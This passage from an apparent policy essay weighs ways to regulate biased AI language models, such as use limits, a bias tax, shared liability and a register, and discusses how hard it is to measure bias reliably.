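- **Limits on use**, as for drugs with side effects. Regulators could bar a heavily biased model from high-stakes work without banning it altogether.
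- **A bias tax**, as for cars that use a lot of fuel. The amount would depend on how biased the model is and how widely people use it.
- **Shared liability**, as when a builder installs mouldy drywall. The developer would share responsibility with whoever used the model, and would bear more of it after failing to disclose a bias.

These measures suit social bias, where most people agree on which direction is worse, as well as arithmetic slips and contradictions. They fit badly with contested cases, because a tax on loss aversion would require the government to decide how much people should mind losing. Dentella and colleagues regard describing a model's biases as uncontroversial and criticize only decisions about what to correct. A register could therefore list a model's attitude to risk without treating it as a fault, and penalties could apply only to errors that nobody defends.

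Bias is also hard to measure. The yes–no bias that Huang measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly halved when the prompt listed "no" first, so a tax based on one layout could be almost double a tax based on the other. Developers could also train their models on published tests, and a model that does well on a famous puzzle may still reason badly about a disguised version. Auditors would need several wordings of each question and a supply of new questions.

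Limits on use are the easiest of the four to defend because they require a judgement only about a particular job. Schneier and Sanders similarly argue that people should confine AI decision-making to tasks that suit its real abilities.

When the standard depends on taste or values, the person who will live with the result has a better claim to choose that standard than a developer or a regulator. A model advising a patient on two treatments could calculate the risks correctly, state them as both death rates and survival rates, and ask how much risk the patient would accept, although the developer would still have decided how to phrase the question.
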